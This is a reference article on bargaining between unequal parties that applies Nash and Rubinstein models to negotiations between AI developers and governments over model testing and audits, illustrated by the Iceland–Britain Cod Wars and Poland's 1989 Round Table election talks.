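# Bargaining between AI developers and governments over oversight when power is unequal

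## Bargaining between unequal parties: the basic theory

Governments and AI companies bargain over *oversight terms*, the rules on who may test a model before release, what the developer must disclose, whether outsiders may audit it, which uses are off limits and what penalties follow a breach. Most of these companies are *frontier developers*, which train the most capable AI models of their time. The two sides seldom have equal power. One side often writes most of the rules of the process, such as a drafting committee, testing programme or procurement contract, and the other has to decide whether to take part.

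A process of this kind is *restricted*, meaning its rules favour the stronger side but do not completely fix the outcome. The weaker party can accept the process and try to do well within it. It can refuse to sign, stand for election or take part. Or it can threaten to refuse, hoping the stronger side will improve the rules to keep it in.

Which side is weaker varies from case to case. A government can pass laws, withhold contracts and shut a company out of a market, and a developer with one large public customer has little leverage in return. But a small agency cannot test a model if the developer denies it access, and a government that wants a developer's investment, jobs or technology has reason to treat it leniently even if nobody lobbies (political scientists call this structural power). *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) argues that money, skill and military strength do not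 always help in bargaining and can even do harm. For example, a government too weak to collect its own taxes may, because of that weakness, get aid that donors would deny to a stronger one.

### Dividing the gains from an agreement

The usual starting point is the Nash bargaining solution. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked what two parties should each expect from a chance to cooperate if both are highly rational, know each other's preferences and bargain equally well. The answer depends on each party's *disagreement payoff*, which is what it has while there is no agreement.

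Nash set out conditions that a reasonable answer should meet. No other available deal should be better for both parties. If their positions are interchangeable, they should gain equally. Removing deals they would not have chosen should not change their choice. The only rule that meets all the conditions is to pick the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement payoffs. Where they can divide money, or something that works like money, each party gets its disagreement payoff plus half of whatever the agreement adds.

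Suppose that an agreement on testing and use is worth 100 in total to a developer and a government. Without it, the developer has 10 and the government has 40, so the agreement adds 50. Each side gets 25 of that gain, which leaves the developer with 35 and the government with 65. This split maximizes the product of the two gains, which is 25 × 25 = 625. If the developer got 40 and the government 60, for example, the product would be 30 × 20 = 600.

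The government gets nearly twice as much as the developer although, by assumption, it is no better at bargaining. Its whole advantage comes from having a higher payoff than the developer if they reach no deal. In general, the developer's share is half of (100 + the developer's disagreement payoff − the government's), so the split depends only on the gap between the two disagreement payoffs.

The example measures both parties' gains on a common scale, although there is no obvious way to compare a developer's revenue with a government's confidence that a model is safe. Nash's product rule doesn't need a common scale, but without one it doesn't imply an even division of the surplus. The numbers here are best taken as showing the direction in which a change moves the terms.

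### Threats, and when to believe them

Nash's 1950 paper covers only cases in which neither party can hurt the other without its consent, but a government can hurt a developer. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to threats. In this version, each party first announces what it will do if the talks fail, and is bound by the announcement. The threats set the disagreement payoffs, and the parties then bargain as before.

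The government in the example could threaten a blacklisting, an order that stops public bodies and their contractors from buying the developer's products. Carrying it out would move the disagreement payoffs to −30 for the developer and 30 for the government. These add up to zero, so an agreement now creates the full 100. Each side gets 50 of that on top of its disagreement payoff, which leaves the developer with 20 and the government with 80. The threat alone gains the government 15, even though carrying it out would lower its own disagreement payoff by 10.

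Developers can make threats too. Suppose the developer in this example could threaten to withdraw a model that public agencies already depend on, and withdrawal would leave it with 5 and the government with 10. Its share would then rise from 35 to 47.5.

| Threat in force | Developer without a deal | Government without a deal | Developer's share | Government's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 40 | 35 | 65 |
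| Government: blacklisting | −30 | 30 | 20 | 80 |
| Developer: withdrawal | 5 | 10 | 47.5 | 52.5 |

Either threat gets the side making it a better deal, because carrying it out would hurt the other side more. Kalai and Kalai, in *Cooperation in Two Person Games Revisited*, point out that all the major theories of two-party bargaining with threats, not only Nash's, give the same answer when the parties know each other's payoffs and can transfer them one for one, as they can here.

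All of this assumes that the developer believes the threat. If the talks fail, the government gets 40 by doing nothing and 30 by going ahead with the blacklisting, so it is better off doing nothing. A developer that can work this out will ignore the warning, and the split goes back to 35 and 65. A *credible threat* is one that its maker would have reason to carry out if the other side ignored it, and the blacklisting, as it stands, is not credible. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, a survey by Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), describes threats that are not credible as bombast, which an opponent can dismiss. Nash's 1953 model avoids the difficulty by having the parties commit themselves at the start, but *Commitments to Threat Strategies in Nash Bargaining* (Mao, 1993) points out that committing is in principle voluntary, so a fuller model has to include the decision to commit.

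A threat that both sides only partly believe still shifts the terms, but by less than one they fully believe. If both put the chance of the blacklisting at one half, the average disagreement payoffs are −10 for the developer and 35 for the government, and the developer gets 27.5 from the deal.

Schelling argues that when carrying out a threat would be a loss, a party must bind itself to make the threat credible: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000, and shows the bet to the seller. Paying $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to the buyer, so the seller can either take $16,000 or lose the sale.

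Governments have commitment devices similar to the bet. An executive that negotiates under a statute has a firm position if the legislature will not meet in time to change the law. Ministers can make public statements that they could not retract without disgrace. A government can also hand the matter to an agent whose career depends on carrying out the threat. Reputation is perhaps the most important device for AI oversight, because a government deals repeatedly with several developers. A government that loses 10 by blacklisting one developer today may gain more than 10 if other suppliers then take its threats seriously, and in that case the threat is credible. Similarly, *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) found that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated dealings with contracts than in Nash's single encounter.

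But commitment can backfire. Suppose the government binds itself to accept no less than 80 when the developer has already bound itself to accept no less than 35. Their demands total 115, but there is only 100 to divide, so both get their disagreement payoffs.

Schelling also described a defence that matters a good deal to weaker parties, which is to avoid negotiating. A stronger party may have a threat that it cannot decently make on its own but can attach to an ordinary negotiation. In Schelling's example, two countries are discussing tariffs on cheese and cars, and one threatens a purely punitive tariff on something else. If the other country's delegates have authority to discuss only cheese and cars, the threat has to wait for another occasion. Refusing to negotiate, or being unable to, protects a party in the same way. A developer that opens a general negotiation with a government therefore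 risks bringing its unrelated contracts into the talks.

### Alternating offers and outside options

Nash's formula leaves out the haggling, which Ariel Rubinstein modeled in 1982 as a series of alternating offers. Two parties have 100 to divide. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts or waits a round and makes a counter-proposal, with no limit on the number of rounds. A sum that arrives one round later is worth only a fraction δ of its value now. This fraction, called the *discount factor*, is close to 1 for a patient party.

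Suppose two equally patient parties are splitting 100 and the proposer keeps x. If the responder refuses, it becomes the proposer and can keep x one round later, which is worth δx to it now. The proposer must therefore leave the responder δx and has no reason to leave more. So 100 − x = δx, and x = 100/(1 + δ). With δ at 0.9 the proposer keeps about 52.6, and with δ at 0.99 about 50.3. As the rounds get shorter, the advantage of going first shrinks towards zero and the split approaches 50–50. Rubinstein proved that this formula gives the only outcome in which neither party relies on a threat it would not carry out, and that the parties agree at once.

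In this model, a party's bargaining power comes from its patience. When the rounds are very short, the parties' shares are inversely proportional to their discount rates. If a developer with a launch date to meet discounts at 10% a year and the government at 5%, the developer gets a third and the government two thirds. The government could just as easily be the less patient party, for example if a minister needs an announcement before an election. Binmore and colleagues also report a harsher variant, in which each party pays a fixed cost for every round of delay. If the party with the lower cost makes the first offer, it gets everything, however small the difference.

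The discussion so far has assumed that neither party can walk away. An *outside option* is what a party gets if it leaves the talks for good (negotiation research calls the best one a BATNA, for best alternative to a negotiated agreement). It differs from the disagreement payoff, which a party receives while the talks are still open. During a strike, the disagreement payoffs are what the workers live on and what the firm still earns, whereas a worker's outside option is a job elsewhere.

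The two work differently. In the earlier example, equally patient parties have 100 to divide and nothing coming in while they talk, so each expects 50. Giving the developer an outside option worth 30, perhaps a smaller market with lighter rules, doesn't change the split. The developer could threaten to leave, but the government knows it would be giving up 50 to get 30. If the option is worth 60, the threat is credible, and the government has to offer 60 to keep the developer from leaving. It need not offer more, so the split is 60 and 40.

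Economists had often handled this by putting the outside option into Nash's formula as if it were a disagreement payoff. That method would give the developer 65 if the option were worth 30, and 80 if it were worth 60. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) compared the two approaches and argued that an outside option is irrelevant unless its holder would actually take it, a prediction that did well in their laboratory tests. In *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, Ray and Vohra (2024) derived a similar asymmetry from general axioms, in which the parties subtract disagreement payoffs from the total before dividing it, while outside options only rule out deals that would give someone less than they could get by leaving.

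*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) shows that alternating offers lead to Nash's split when the loss from delay becomes negligible, provided the disagreement point is chosen correctly. The timing of a sanction therefore matters in bargaining over oversight. A blacklisting that takes effect during the talks lowers the developer's disagreement payoff, so the developer gets worse terms. One that the government will impose only after the developer has left for good lowers its outside option instead, which does not weaken the bargaining position of a developer that was never going to leave.

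The result depends on when a party can walk out. It holds when a party can leave only after hearing and rejecting an offer, because the other side then always has a last chance to improve its terms. Binmore and colleagues note that if a party can instead leave as soon as the other side rejects an offer from it, there are several possible outcomes, and in some of them the other side takes "this is my final offer" seriously.

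Another difficulty arises when the outside option is itself a negotiation. Abreu and Manea (2025), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller with one item and two possible buyers. Suppose the item is worth 100 to one buyer and 60 to the other. The principle predicts a sale to the first buyer at about 60. They show that any price from 50 to 100 is possible when the parties' behaviour can depend on how earlier rounds went. The price can fall below 60 if everyone expects the seller to return immediately to whichever buyer has just refused, because the buyers then hardly compete. It can rise above 60 if the first buyer fears that refusing will lead the seller into long, fruitless talks with the other. A developer playing two governments off against each other is in a similar position, and its alternative is worth only what the second government can be expected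 to concede.

### When to take part

In the models so far, the parties divide a known sum and know what they will get. The outcome of a restricted process is less certain. A regulator that joins a company's testing programme may or may not get the access it wants, and the company determines how likely that is. The regulator may also suffer a loss, called the *legitimacy cost*, because its participation makes the company's rules look fair.

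A simple rule puts these pieces together. It is this reference's own simplification and does not come from the works discussed above. Let p be the chance of winning inside the process, W the value of winning, L the value of taking part and losing, C the legitimacy cost, and R the payoff from refusal. The weaker party should join if

p × W + (1 − p) × L − C ≥ R.

Suppose that p is 0.2, winning is worth 100, losing is worth 10 and refusing is worth 5. Before subtracting the legitimacy cost, taking part is worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 28. The party should therefore join if the legitimacy cost is below 23 and refuse if it is above 23. For example, taking part is worth 13 if the legitimacy cost is 15, but only 3 if it is 25.

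A one-in-five chance of winning is thus not in itself a reason to stay out. Losing inside the process can still be worth more than refusing to take part, for instance because the loser has seen documents or met officials it otherwise would not have. Whether taking part is worthwhile in this example depends on the legitimacy cost, which is the hardest quantity to measure.

The rule also shows when a threat to refuse is credible. With a legitimacy cost of 15, the threat is not credible, because the weaker party would be giving up 13 to get 5. With a cost of 25, the weaker party would stay out, so a stronger side that wants it to take part has to offer something. The offer may be small, since raising the weaker party's chance of winning from 20% to a little over 22% is enough. This matches the result for outside options, where a party that can credibly leave gets what leaving is worth and not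 much more.

The rule simplifies in ways that could change the answer. It treats C as the same whether the party wins or loses, though people may not hold participation against a winner. It also treats R, the value of refusing, as fixed, but R probably depends on how many others refuse. A single absence is easy to ignore, but if most invited parties stay away, the process may no longer look fair to anyone.

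### Two traditions

Negotiation theory mostly takes the setup of a negotiation as given and asks how a party can do better within it. Binmore and colleagues explicitly assume an unambiguous procedure and set aside the question of what a just agreement would be. In Nash's and Rubinstein's models, a party never does worse by negotiating, because it can always turn down a bad offer and keep what it had. The models leave out any harm that negotiating might do to legitimacy.

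Political scientists also ask who set up the negotiation. In the terms of the rule above, somebody chose p by deciding who drafts the text, who votes on it and what is on the agenda. A weaker party may gain more by contesting those decisions than by arguing well once they are settled. Political scientists also ask what taking part legitimises, and in whose eyes. The two traditions overlap. Schelling, writing as an economist, devoted pages to agendas and the choice of forum, and asked whether each side can observe the other's compliance.

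They differ most over who enforces the result. Nash assumed in 1953 that the parties' agreement would be enforceable, but many oversight terms are voluntary agreements, which have no legal force and which developers often make while a law is still possible. Even a binding agreement can face a commitment problem, in which one side will later be strong enough to break its word and has no way to commit now to keeping it. Such doubts can reverse the decision to take part. In the example with a legitimacy cost of 15, suppose there is only a 50% chance that the stronger side will honour a win, and that a win it does not honour is worth no more than a loss. Winning is then worth 55 instead of 100 and taking part is worth 4, so the weaker party does better to refuse.

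## What negotiation research says about weaker parties

In bargaining models, each side's payoffs are given. Researchers who study real negotiations have to work out where the payoffs come from, and they often find that weak countries do better against strong ones than their wealth or armies would suggest. Zartman and Rubin (2000), in *Power and Negotiation*, tried to explain why. Zartman (2008), in *Negotiation and Conflict Management*, calls the problem the Structuralists' Paradox. Weaker and stronger parties do negotiate, and the weaker one usually gains something, even though a weaker party that expects to lose should avoid negotiating and a stronger party that expects to win should have no need to.

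The paradox arises if power means resources. Zartman and Rubin instead define power as an action one party takes to try to move another. It works by changing what an option is worth to the other side. An army can make refusal less attractive, and so can a newspaper campaign or a complaint from an ally.

### Borrowing power

The book compares ten negotiations between countries. In six of them, both sides agreed on who was stronger, as when Canada negotiated free trade with the United States in 1986–87. The stronger side generally began with a take-it-or-leave-it offer and, if the weaker side hesitated, added pressure to make refusal more painful. The weaker states all resisted, using tactics such as stalling, walking out, looking for allies and arguing over details.

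Zartman describes these tactics as borrowing power. Nepal borrowed it from its opponent by telling India that a long-standing neighbour deserved special consideration. Andorra borrowed it from third parties by playing France off against Spain. Canada borrowed it from rules by demanding a procedure for settling later disputes as a condition of its agreement. Timing also helped weaker parties, because the stronger side often set the framework and then turned to other business while the weaker side worked on the details. In talks about AI oversight, such details might include how many days before release a tester gets access to a model.

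Borrowing works only if the stronger side wants something in return, even if only a good relationship. At the 1992 United Nations conference on environment and development, the industrial countries got an agreement on the environment and largely ignored what poorer countries wanted on development. Zartman links this to the end of the Cold War, after which rich countries had less reason to keep poor ones friendly.

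The book also reports that talks between unequal parties tended to go more smoothly and satisfy both sides more than talks between equals. Most researchers, Zartman included, had expected the opposite. Zartman and Rubin's explanation is that unequal parties know their roles, while equals put their effort into protecting their status. At the Korean War armistice talks, for example, Chinese and American negotiators were meticulous, sometimes ridiculously so, about equal treatment. Mali and Burkina Faso, two of the world's poorest states, tried just as hard to dominate each other in a border dispute.

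However, hostility could explain the difference between these cases just as well as equality does. The Korean, Mali–Burkina Faso and Arab–Israeli talks, which the book treats as equal or mixed, were all attempts to end a war or make peace after one, while the unequal negotiations concerned trade, aid, water and the environment. The remaining case between equals was a dispute between the United States and Japan over building a fighter aircraft, and Zartman notes that a cooperative relationship held the parties together. *The Importance of Power Balance in Nuclear Arms Negotiations*, a later article, describes theorists as still divided on the question. Talks can also go smoothly because the weaker side has given up most of what it wanted.

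### Overall, issue-specific and tactical power

A party that is weak overall can still be strong on the matter under negotiation. In *Power and Tactics in International Negotiation*, Habeeb (1988) distinguishes a country's overall power, meaning its total resources, from its issue-specific power. Issue-specific power depends on the country's alternatives to a deal, its commitment (how much it cares about the outcome) and its control (how far it can get what it wants without the other side's consent). Tactical power is the ability to use or change these three factors during the talks.

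Commitment can help a party by making it willing to put up with more, but it can also hurt, because a party that cannot do without a settlement is easier to pressure. A small AI testing agency has very little overall power compared with a frontier developer, but it could have considerable issue-specific power if it alone held the classified knowledge that the developer needed to test a model for weapons risks.

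### Iceland and Britain

The fishing disputes between Iceland and Britain, known as the Cod Wars, show how much these kinds of power can differ. Iceland had fewer than 250,000 people and no army. It extended its fishing limit three times between 1958 and 1976. Each time, British trawlers kept fishing inside the new limit, and the Royal Navy came to protect them. The settlements became steadily worse for Britain. *The Cod and the Cold War* (Guðmundsson, 2006) is the source for most of their terms.

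| Dispute | New limit | Main terms of the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 1958–61 | 12 miles | Three-year adjustment period for British trawlers; either country could take later disagreements over limits to the International Court |
| 1972–73 | 50 miles | Two-year deal capping the British catch at 130,000 tons of cod a year, with the largest trawlers excluded |
| 1975–76 | 200 miles | Access for 24 or 30 British trawlers (accounts differ) for six months |

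Britain's alternative to a deal was to go on fishing under naval protection. From September 1972, Iceland's coastguard made that alternative worse, at little expense, by using a device that cut the wires holding the trawlers' nets. Britain first hired tugboats to keep the coastguard away and then, in May 1973, sent in the navy. In the third dispute Britain deployed 22 frigates against 16 Icelandic vessels, according to a BBC report reprinted in the Macau Daily Times. The two sides rammed each other repeatedly, and several damaged frigates had to go into dock. Iceland was also the more committed side. Its ministers said the country had no other natural resource to rely on, whereas in Britain losing mostly hurt a few ports, many of them around the Humber.

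Both countries belonged to NATO, and Iceland also hosted an American base at Keflavík that Britain's allies wanted because it was important to the alliance's defences in the North Atlantic. In the summer of 1958 Iceland's prime minister and foreign minister threatened to leave NATO and expel the American forces if the Royal Navy came inside the 12-mile limit. Britain sent the navy in anyway, and it had some reason to doubt the threat, since many Icelandic politicians wanted to stay in the alliance.

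The threat became easier to believe once Icelandic leaders presented it as something they might be unable to prevent. In September 1960 Prime Minister Ólafur Thors told British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan that he agreed with him but could not give way, because the communists would then take over the government. Thors's coalition did lack the votes in parliament for a compromise that Britain would have liked. In 1961 Britain accepted roughly what Iceland had offered in 1958. British ministers said that NATO's defences mattered more than the Humber trawler owners' interests.

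In 1973 the pressure on Britain came through NATO. As demands grew in Iceland to close the base, the Icelandic government announced that it would break off diplomatic relations with Britain on 3 October if the British navy was still inside the 50-mile limit. NATO's secretary general, Joseph Luns, then persuaded Britain to withdraw its frigates on condition that Iceland's leaders came to London to negotiate.

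The base's influence in 1976 is harder to judge. Iceland broke off relations with Britain in February, and local people barricaded the roads to Keflavík. But that month British leaders told the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, that they thought the allies overrated Iceland's strategic importance. The United States put real pressure on Britain only at the end. By then 200-mile limits were becoming normal around the world, which Guðmundsson considers the reason Britain surrendered.

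The British foreign secretary, Anthony Crosland, gave parliament a similar explanation in June (Hansard, 1976). He said the only alternative to the agreement was to carry on, with naval costs rising and opinion in NATO turning against Britain. Within months Britain and the European Economic Community (EEC) would adopt 200-mile limits, and any British claim to Icelandic waters would disappear. Britain's disagreement payoff was therefore falling steadily, and Iceland could safely wait.

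Iceland did wait. In January 1976 its prime minister agreed to recommend a two-year deal that would have let Britain catch 65,000 tons of fish, but his coalition partners rejected it. In June, Francis Pym, speaking for the British opposition, complained that the final agreement would allow less than half that amount.

The disputes also involved a commitment problem. Britain made concessions to get the 1961 agreement, but Iceland's opposition parties said at the time they would not respect it once in power. They took office in 1971, declared that the agreement no longer applied, and denied that the International Court had jurisdiction. The agreement had held for about eleven years.

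### Experiments on alternatives and refusal

Experimenters can control which negotiators have an alternative to a deal, which historians cannot do with cases like the Cod Wars. A good alternative might help a negotiator by providing a fallback, a figure to aim for and more confidence. *Alternatives to Having a BATNA in Dyadic Negotiation* (Brett, Pinkley and Jackofsky, 1996) tested these separately by comparing eight combinations of an alternative, a specific goal and self-efficacy, or confidence in one's own ability to negotiate.

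Six of the eight combinations improved negotiators' own results. Having an alternative together with either a goal or self-efficacy also gave them a larger share of what the pair earned, but made the talks more likely to fail.

Whether that trade is worth making depends on the bargainer's alternative to an agreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cautious bargainer has a 95% chance of an agreement worth 50, while one who holds out has a 75% chance of an agreement worth 60. On average, caution is worth 47.5 plus 5% of the alternative's value, and holding out is worth 45 plus 25% of it. Holding out is therefore better only if the alternative is worth more than 12.5.

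These results fit only partly with the earlier experiment by Binmore and colleagues, in which an outside option mattered only if its holder would use it. A goal is not an outside option, and in the standard models it should make no difference. *The Psychology of Negotiation Alternatives*, a review of the research, likewise concludes that alternatives leave much of the variation in outcomes unexplained. A poor alternative can even hurt a negotiator by acting as an anchor that leads them to ask for too little.

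People also refuse offers that are better than nothing. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, so the proposer could keep nearly everything. In the first such experiment, published by Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze in 1982, proposers offered more than a third on average. In many later versions, most offers were between 40% and 50%, and responders turned down about half of the offers below 20%.

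This can make a generous offer more profitable than a low one. If responders refuse an offer of 15 out of 100 half the time, the proposer earns 42.5 on average, while an offer of 40 that everyone accepts earns 60. A weaker party can therefore gain from being known to resent unfair terms, even if refusing would cost it money. In the participation rule from the previous section, resentment lowers the value of accepting a bad deal and so makes refusal more credible. However, the players in these games are usually individuals deciding for themselves, and a company's board or a government department may be less willing to accept a loss in order to reject unfair terms.

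### Tactics for a weaker party

The usual advice to a weaker party is to start by improving its alternative to a deal. Iceland had done this before 1958, when Britain's fishing industry refused to let it land fish at British ports. The ban hurt at first, but Johannesson (2003) describes how Iceland soon found other buyers, above all the Soviet Union, which agreed in 1953 to exchange oil for fish. The new trade also worried the United States, which pressed Britain over the ban. However, Brett and colleagues found that a negotiator with an alternative may hold out too long.

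A second piece of advice is to form a coalition, which the Program on Negotiation's *Notable Negotiations* calls looking for "strength in numbers". Iceland's most useful partners were countries that Britain needed. In 1976 the French and Dutch governments told their ambassadors in London to press Britain to settle. A large coalition of weak parties may achieve much less, as Zartman (1985) found in *Negotiating From Asymmetry*, which reviews the poor record of negotiations between developing and industrial countries.

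Asking for support can also backfire by forcing others to choose sides. In 1973 a Norwegian diplomat advised Iceland not to take its complaint to the UN Security Council, because the United States and France would then have to side with Britain, which they did not want to do. A regulator runs the same risk when it asks other governments to condemn a developer publicly, as does a political party that calls for an election boycott.

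Adding issues to a negotiation can help when the two sides care about different things. Canada got its dispute settlement procedure because the United States wanted other trade irritants removed. But one side may not be able to deliver what it promises. Iceland's 1973 fishing agreement with Britain was supposed to end EEC restrictions on Icelandic fish, but they stayed in force because Iceland still had no agreement with West Germany. When Britain offered more trade concessions in 1975, Iceland's foreign minister was unimpressed. If a government agency offers a developer faster contracts in return for access to its models, the developer should check that the agency controls those contracts.

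A weaker party can also appeal to an outside standard, such as a scientific finding or a principle that the other side accepts elsewhere. At the 2001 trade talks in Doha, developing countries presented drug patents as a question of public health, which an LSE article cites as a way to change the bargaining without economic or military threats. Such appeals worked less well in Iceland's fishing dispute with Britain. In 1975 scientists from both countries agreed that the fish stocks were in serious trouble, which surprised the chief British negotiator but did not lead to a deal on the size of the catch. Iceland, for its part, did not change its position after the International Court ruled in Britain's favour in 1974. The 200-mile limit, which Britain was about to adopt for itself, finally made a difference.

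Finally, a party can bind itself to a position in public, as Anthropic did when it openly refused some of the Pentagon's terms. Iceland's governments gained from having voters and coalition partners who would not accept a compromise. But a public commitment also makes it harder to back down, as Britain found. After sending the navy to defend what it called historic rights, the British government had to explain to angry trawler owners why it was giving those rights up, and members of parliament asked why it had begun a fight it would not finish.

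Binding also works badly if the other side misreads it. Icelandic politicians argued in public about tactics, and Guðmundsson thinks this led the British to believe, wrongly, that the politicians were divided over the fishing limit itself. *Power dynamics in negotiation (2005)* distinguishes the power negotiators think each side has from the power each side really has.

### How far the successes generalise

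A colleague of Rubin's recalled in Tufts Magazine that the head of a large Indian university dismissed Rubin's case for teaching negotiation by calling talks between the weak and the strong "a dialogue between the lamb and the lion". On this view, Iceland's case is famous because it is rare. Historians seldom write about weaker parties that give in at once or never dare to ask.

Selection of this kind can make a tactic look far better than it is. Suppose that 100 weaker parties hold out for better terms and 20 of them succeed. If researchers write about 16 of the successes and 4 of the failures, holding out will seem to work 80% of the time instead of 20%.

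Zartman and Rubin have a partial answer. They chose mostly unequal negotiations because these are common and theoretically interesting, and their cases include the disappointing 1992 conference as well as successes. Selection also matters less for comparisons within a single dispute. Even if Iceland was unusual, its coalition turned down one offer in January 1976 and got better terms from the same opponent in June. In experiments, the researchers decide who gets an alternative, so fame doesn't affect which cases are studied.

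None of this shows how often weaker parties succeed. Steinsson counts four Icelandic victories, including the dispute over the landing ban, but they are not four independent tests. All four were disputes between Iceland and Britain over the same fish, at a time when other NATO members wanted to keep both countries in the alliance and the law of the sea was moving in Iceland's direction. A regulator or developer with nothing like the Keflavík base to withhold has much less reason to expect such results.

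## Poland, 1989: Solidarity accepts a restricted election

In 1989 Poland's communist government invited the banned trade union Solidarity to take part in an election that reserved 65% of the seats in the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, for the communist party and its allies. Solidarity accepted these rules in April, and in June it won nearly every seat open to it. In August it formed a government with the party's former allies.

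The government wanted Solidarity's participation because party leaders thought Poles would put up with painful economic reforms only if the opposition shared responsibility for them. Solidarity could withhold that participation, but it had nothing like Iceland's military base to bargain with.

### What each side could do without a deal

For *The Collapse of Communist Power in Poland*, Hayden interviewed the party's main negotiators, mostly in 1999 and 2000. Several traced the talks to a failed 1987 referendum on economic reform, in which just over 40% of eligible voters backed the government. General Wojciech Jaruzelski, the party's leader, told Czechoslovak colleagues that he wanted to "neutralize" Solidarity during a difficult year or two.

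The party could have carried on alone for a while, but its prospects without a deal were getting worse. Prime Minister Mieczysław Rakowski at first hoped to reform the system from above without consulting the opposition, as Brazil's military rulers had done. But when the party's negotiators discussed their alternatives in February 1989, most agreed that without a deal they would face a physical confrontation with a more radical generation within two or three years.

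Solidarity was also weak. The government had banned it after imposing martial law in December 1981. Stanisław Ciosek, a member of the party's Politburo, put its 1988 membership at about 2 million, down from 10 million. Its strikes that year drew little support. Younger militants were challenging Lech Wałęsa and the other leaders, who risked losing control of the movement if they waited. Kennedy (2002), in *Negotiating Revolution in Poland*, drew on interviews with participants from both camps and concluded that most would agree the talks grew out of everyone's weakness.

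In the autumn of 1988 Rakowski offered the opposition several ministries, but Solidarity still declined, partly because its supporters would have seen opposition ministers as traitors. Reykowski, a psychologist who led the party's team on political reform, told Hayden that the leadership gradually understood that an opposition that looked like another satellite party would be of no use to it. Because Solidarity would have lost legitimacy by joining on bad terms, the party had its own reason to improve them.

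In September 1988 the leadership was still circulating a paper that ruled out Solidarity's return. Four months later the party's Central Committee agreed to talks on legalising it, but only after Jaruzelski, Rakowski, Interior Minister Czesław Kiszczak and one other leader threatened to resign. Kiszczak later called the threat a trick.

The two sides then argued about who should move first. At Magdalenka, near Warsaw, on 27 January 1989, the party wanted an agreement on elections and a promise of no strikes before it legalised the union. Solidarity wanted legal status first. Its negotiator Bronisław Geremek said a slow process would not hurt Solidarity, since it would give new union staff time to develop. The party agreed to commit to legalisation in the opening speech of the formal talks, and Solidarity said it would consider the talks void if the speech left out that commitment.

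### The terms

The formal negotiations, known as the Round Table, ran from 6 February to 5 April. In mid-February the party sent its regional secretaries a memo describing the election it had in mind as "non-confrontational, but competitive". Every seat would have at least two candidates, but all of them would promise not to attack the party's leading role or the alliance with the Soviet Union, and not to argue about who was to blame for martial law. The two sides would also agree in advance on how to divide most of the seats. In the copy that Hayden reprints, someone has crossed out 138, the number of freely contested seats, and written in 69.

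| Issue | Party's earlier plan | Agreement of April 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Solidarity | No return to legal status | Legal again |
| Sejm (460 seats) | 69 seats open to all and 73 set aside for the opposition | 161 seats (35%) open to competition |
| Senate | Appointed, with mainly advisory powers | 100 freely elected seats and a veto over laws |
| President | Always a party member, with wide powers | Chosen by both houses together, with wide powers |

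The party agreed to a freely elected Senate almost by accident. Aleksander Kwaśniewski, a young minister on the party's side, proposed it at Magdalenka, apparently without consulting his colleagues, if Solidarity would accept the reserved seats and a strong presidency. The party's spokesman, Jerzy Urban, told foreign journalists about the idea before the Politburo could discuss it. Reykowski recalled that by the time the Politburo met, it had no choice. Urban's statement committed the party to a concession, whereas Schelling had described public statements as a way for negotiators to hold out for more.

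The party's negotiators worried much more about the Sejm. On 14 March Kiszczak told the Politburo that the only open question about the Senate was how large a majority the Sejm would need to override its veto. The party wanted three-fifths, or 276 votes, and Solidarity wanted two-thirds, or 307. With 299 reserved seats, the party could override the Senate alone under the first rule but would be eight votes short under the second. The party accepted two-thirds, and Ciosek hoped to find the missing votes among Solidarity members who also belonged to the party.

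The presidency looked safe as well. The two houses would vote together, and Jaruzelski would need 281 of their 560 votes to be elected. The party and its allies would have 299 even if they lost every seat in the Senate. But the party alone did not have a majority in either house, so all its guarantees depended on the loyalty of small allied parties that had never had a real choice of partner.

### Kaminski's model

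In *How Communism Could Have Been Saved*, Kaminski (1999) formally analyzed the bargaining over the electoral law to explain why the party agreed to all this. In a simplified version of the model, the party and Solidarity each want as many seats as possible. They can agree on one of several electoral laws or reach no deal, in which case there is no election of this kind. A law is feasible only if both expect to do better under it than without a deal.

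Each side needs a forecast of its own support to compare the laws. If the party expects a share v of the vote, and a law would turn that share into s(v) seats, the party should sign when it prefers s(v) seats to no agreement. If several laws pass this test for both sides, the party should press for the one that gives it the most seats. Both decisions depend on v, which the party greatly overestimated.

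The estimate came largely from opinion polls. In a January 1989 poll by the polling centre CBOS, 26% of respondents, or about a third of those who had an opinion, said the party served society well. Kaminski identified three reasons why such polls overstated the party's support. About 30% of people refused to answer, and many of them were Solidarity supporters who wanted nothing to do with official institutions. Some who did answer were afraid to be honest. The party also controlled most of the media people saw and read, an advantage that shrank once Solidarity could campaign.

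Party leaders were also optimistic. Andrzej Werblan, a former Politburo member, told Hayden that officials at headquarters expected to win 64 of the 100 Senate seats. One of Jaruzelski's closest associates even warned colleagues not to win by so much that they marginalised Solidarity.

### How votes became seats

The party proposed majority voting with a run-off. In most provinces voters chose two senators, and a candidate needed more than half the votes to win in the first round. Suppose 70,000 of a province's 100,000 voters support both Solidarity candidates. Both candidates pass 50,000 votes and take the two seats. If every province votes the same way, Solidarity wins all 100 seats with 70% of the vote.

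The party liked majority voting because it expected to win about 30 rural provinces out of 49. The next table compares an invented forecast of that kind with figures close to the real result.

| Party's share of the vote | Senate seats, majority voting | Senate seats, proportional system |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast: 55% in 30 rural provinces, 35% in the other 19 | 60 | 47 |
| Close to the real result: 25% everywhere | 0 | 25 |

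Under a proportional system, the party would win 13 fewer seats if this forecast is right, but 25 more if it is wrong. To maximize its expected seats, the party should therefore have preferred a proportional system if it saw more than about a one-in-three chance of the bad result, even if it still thought it would probably win.

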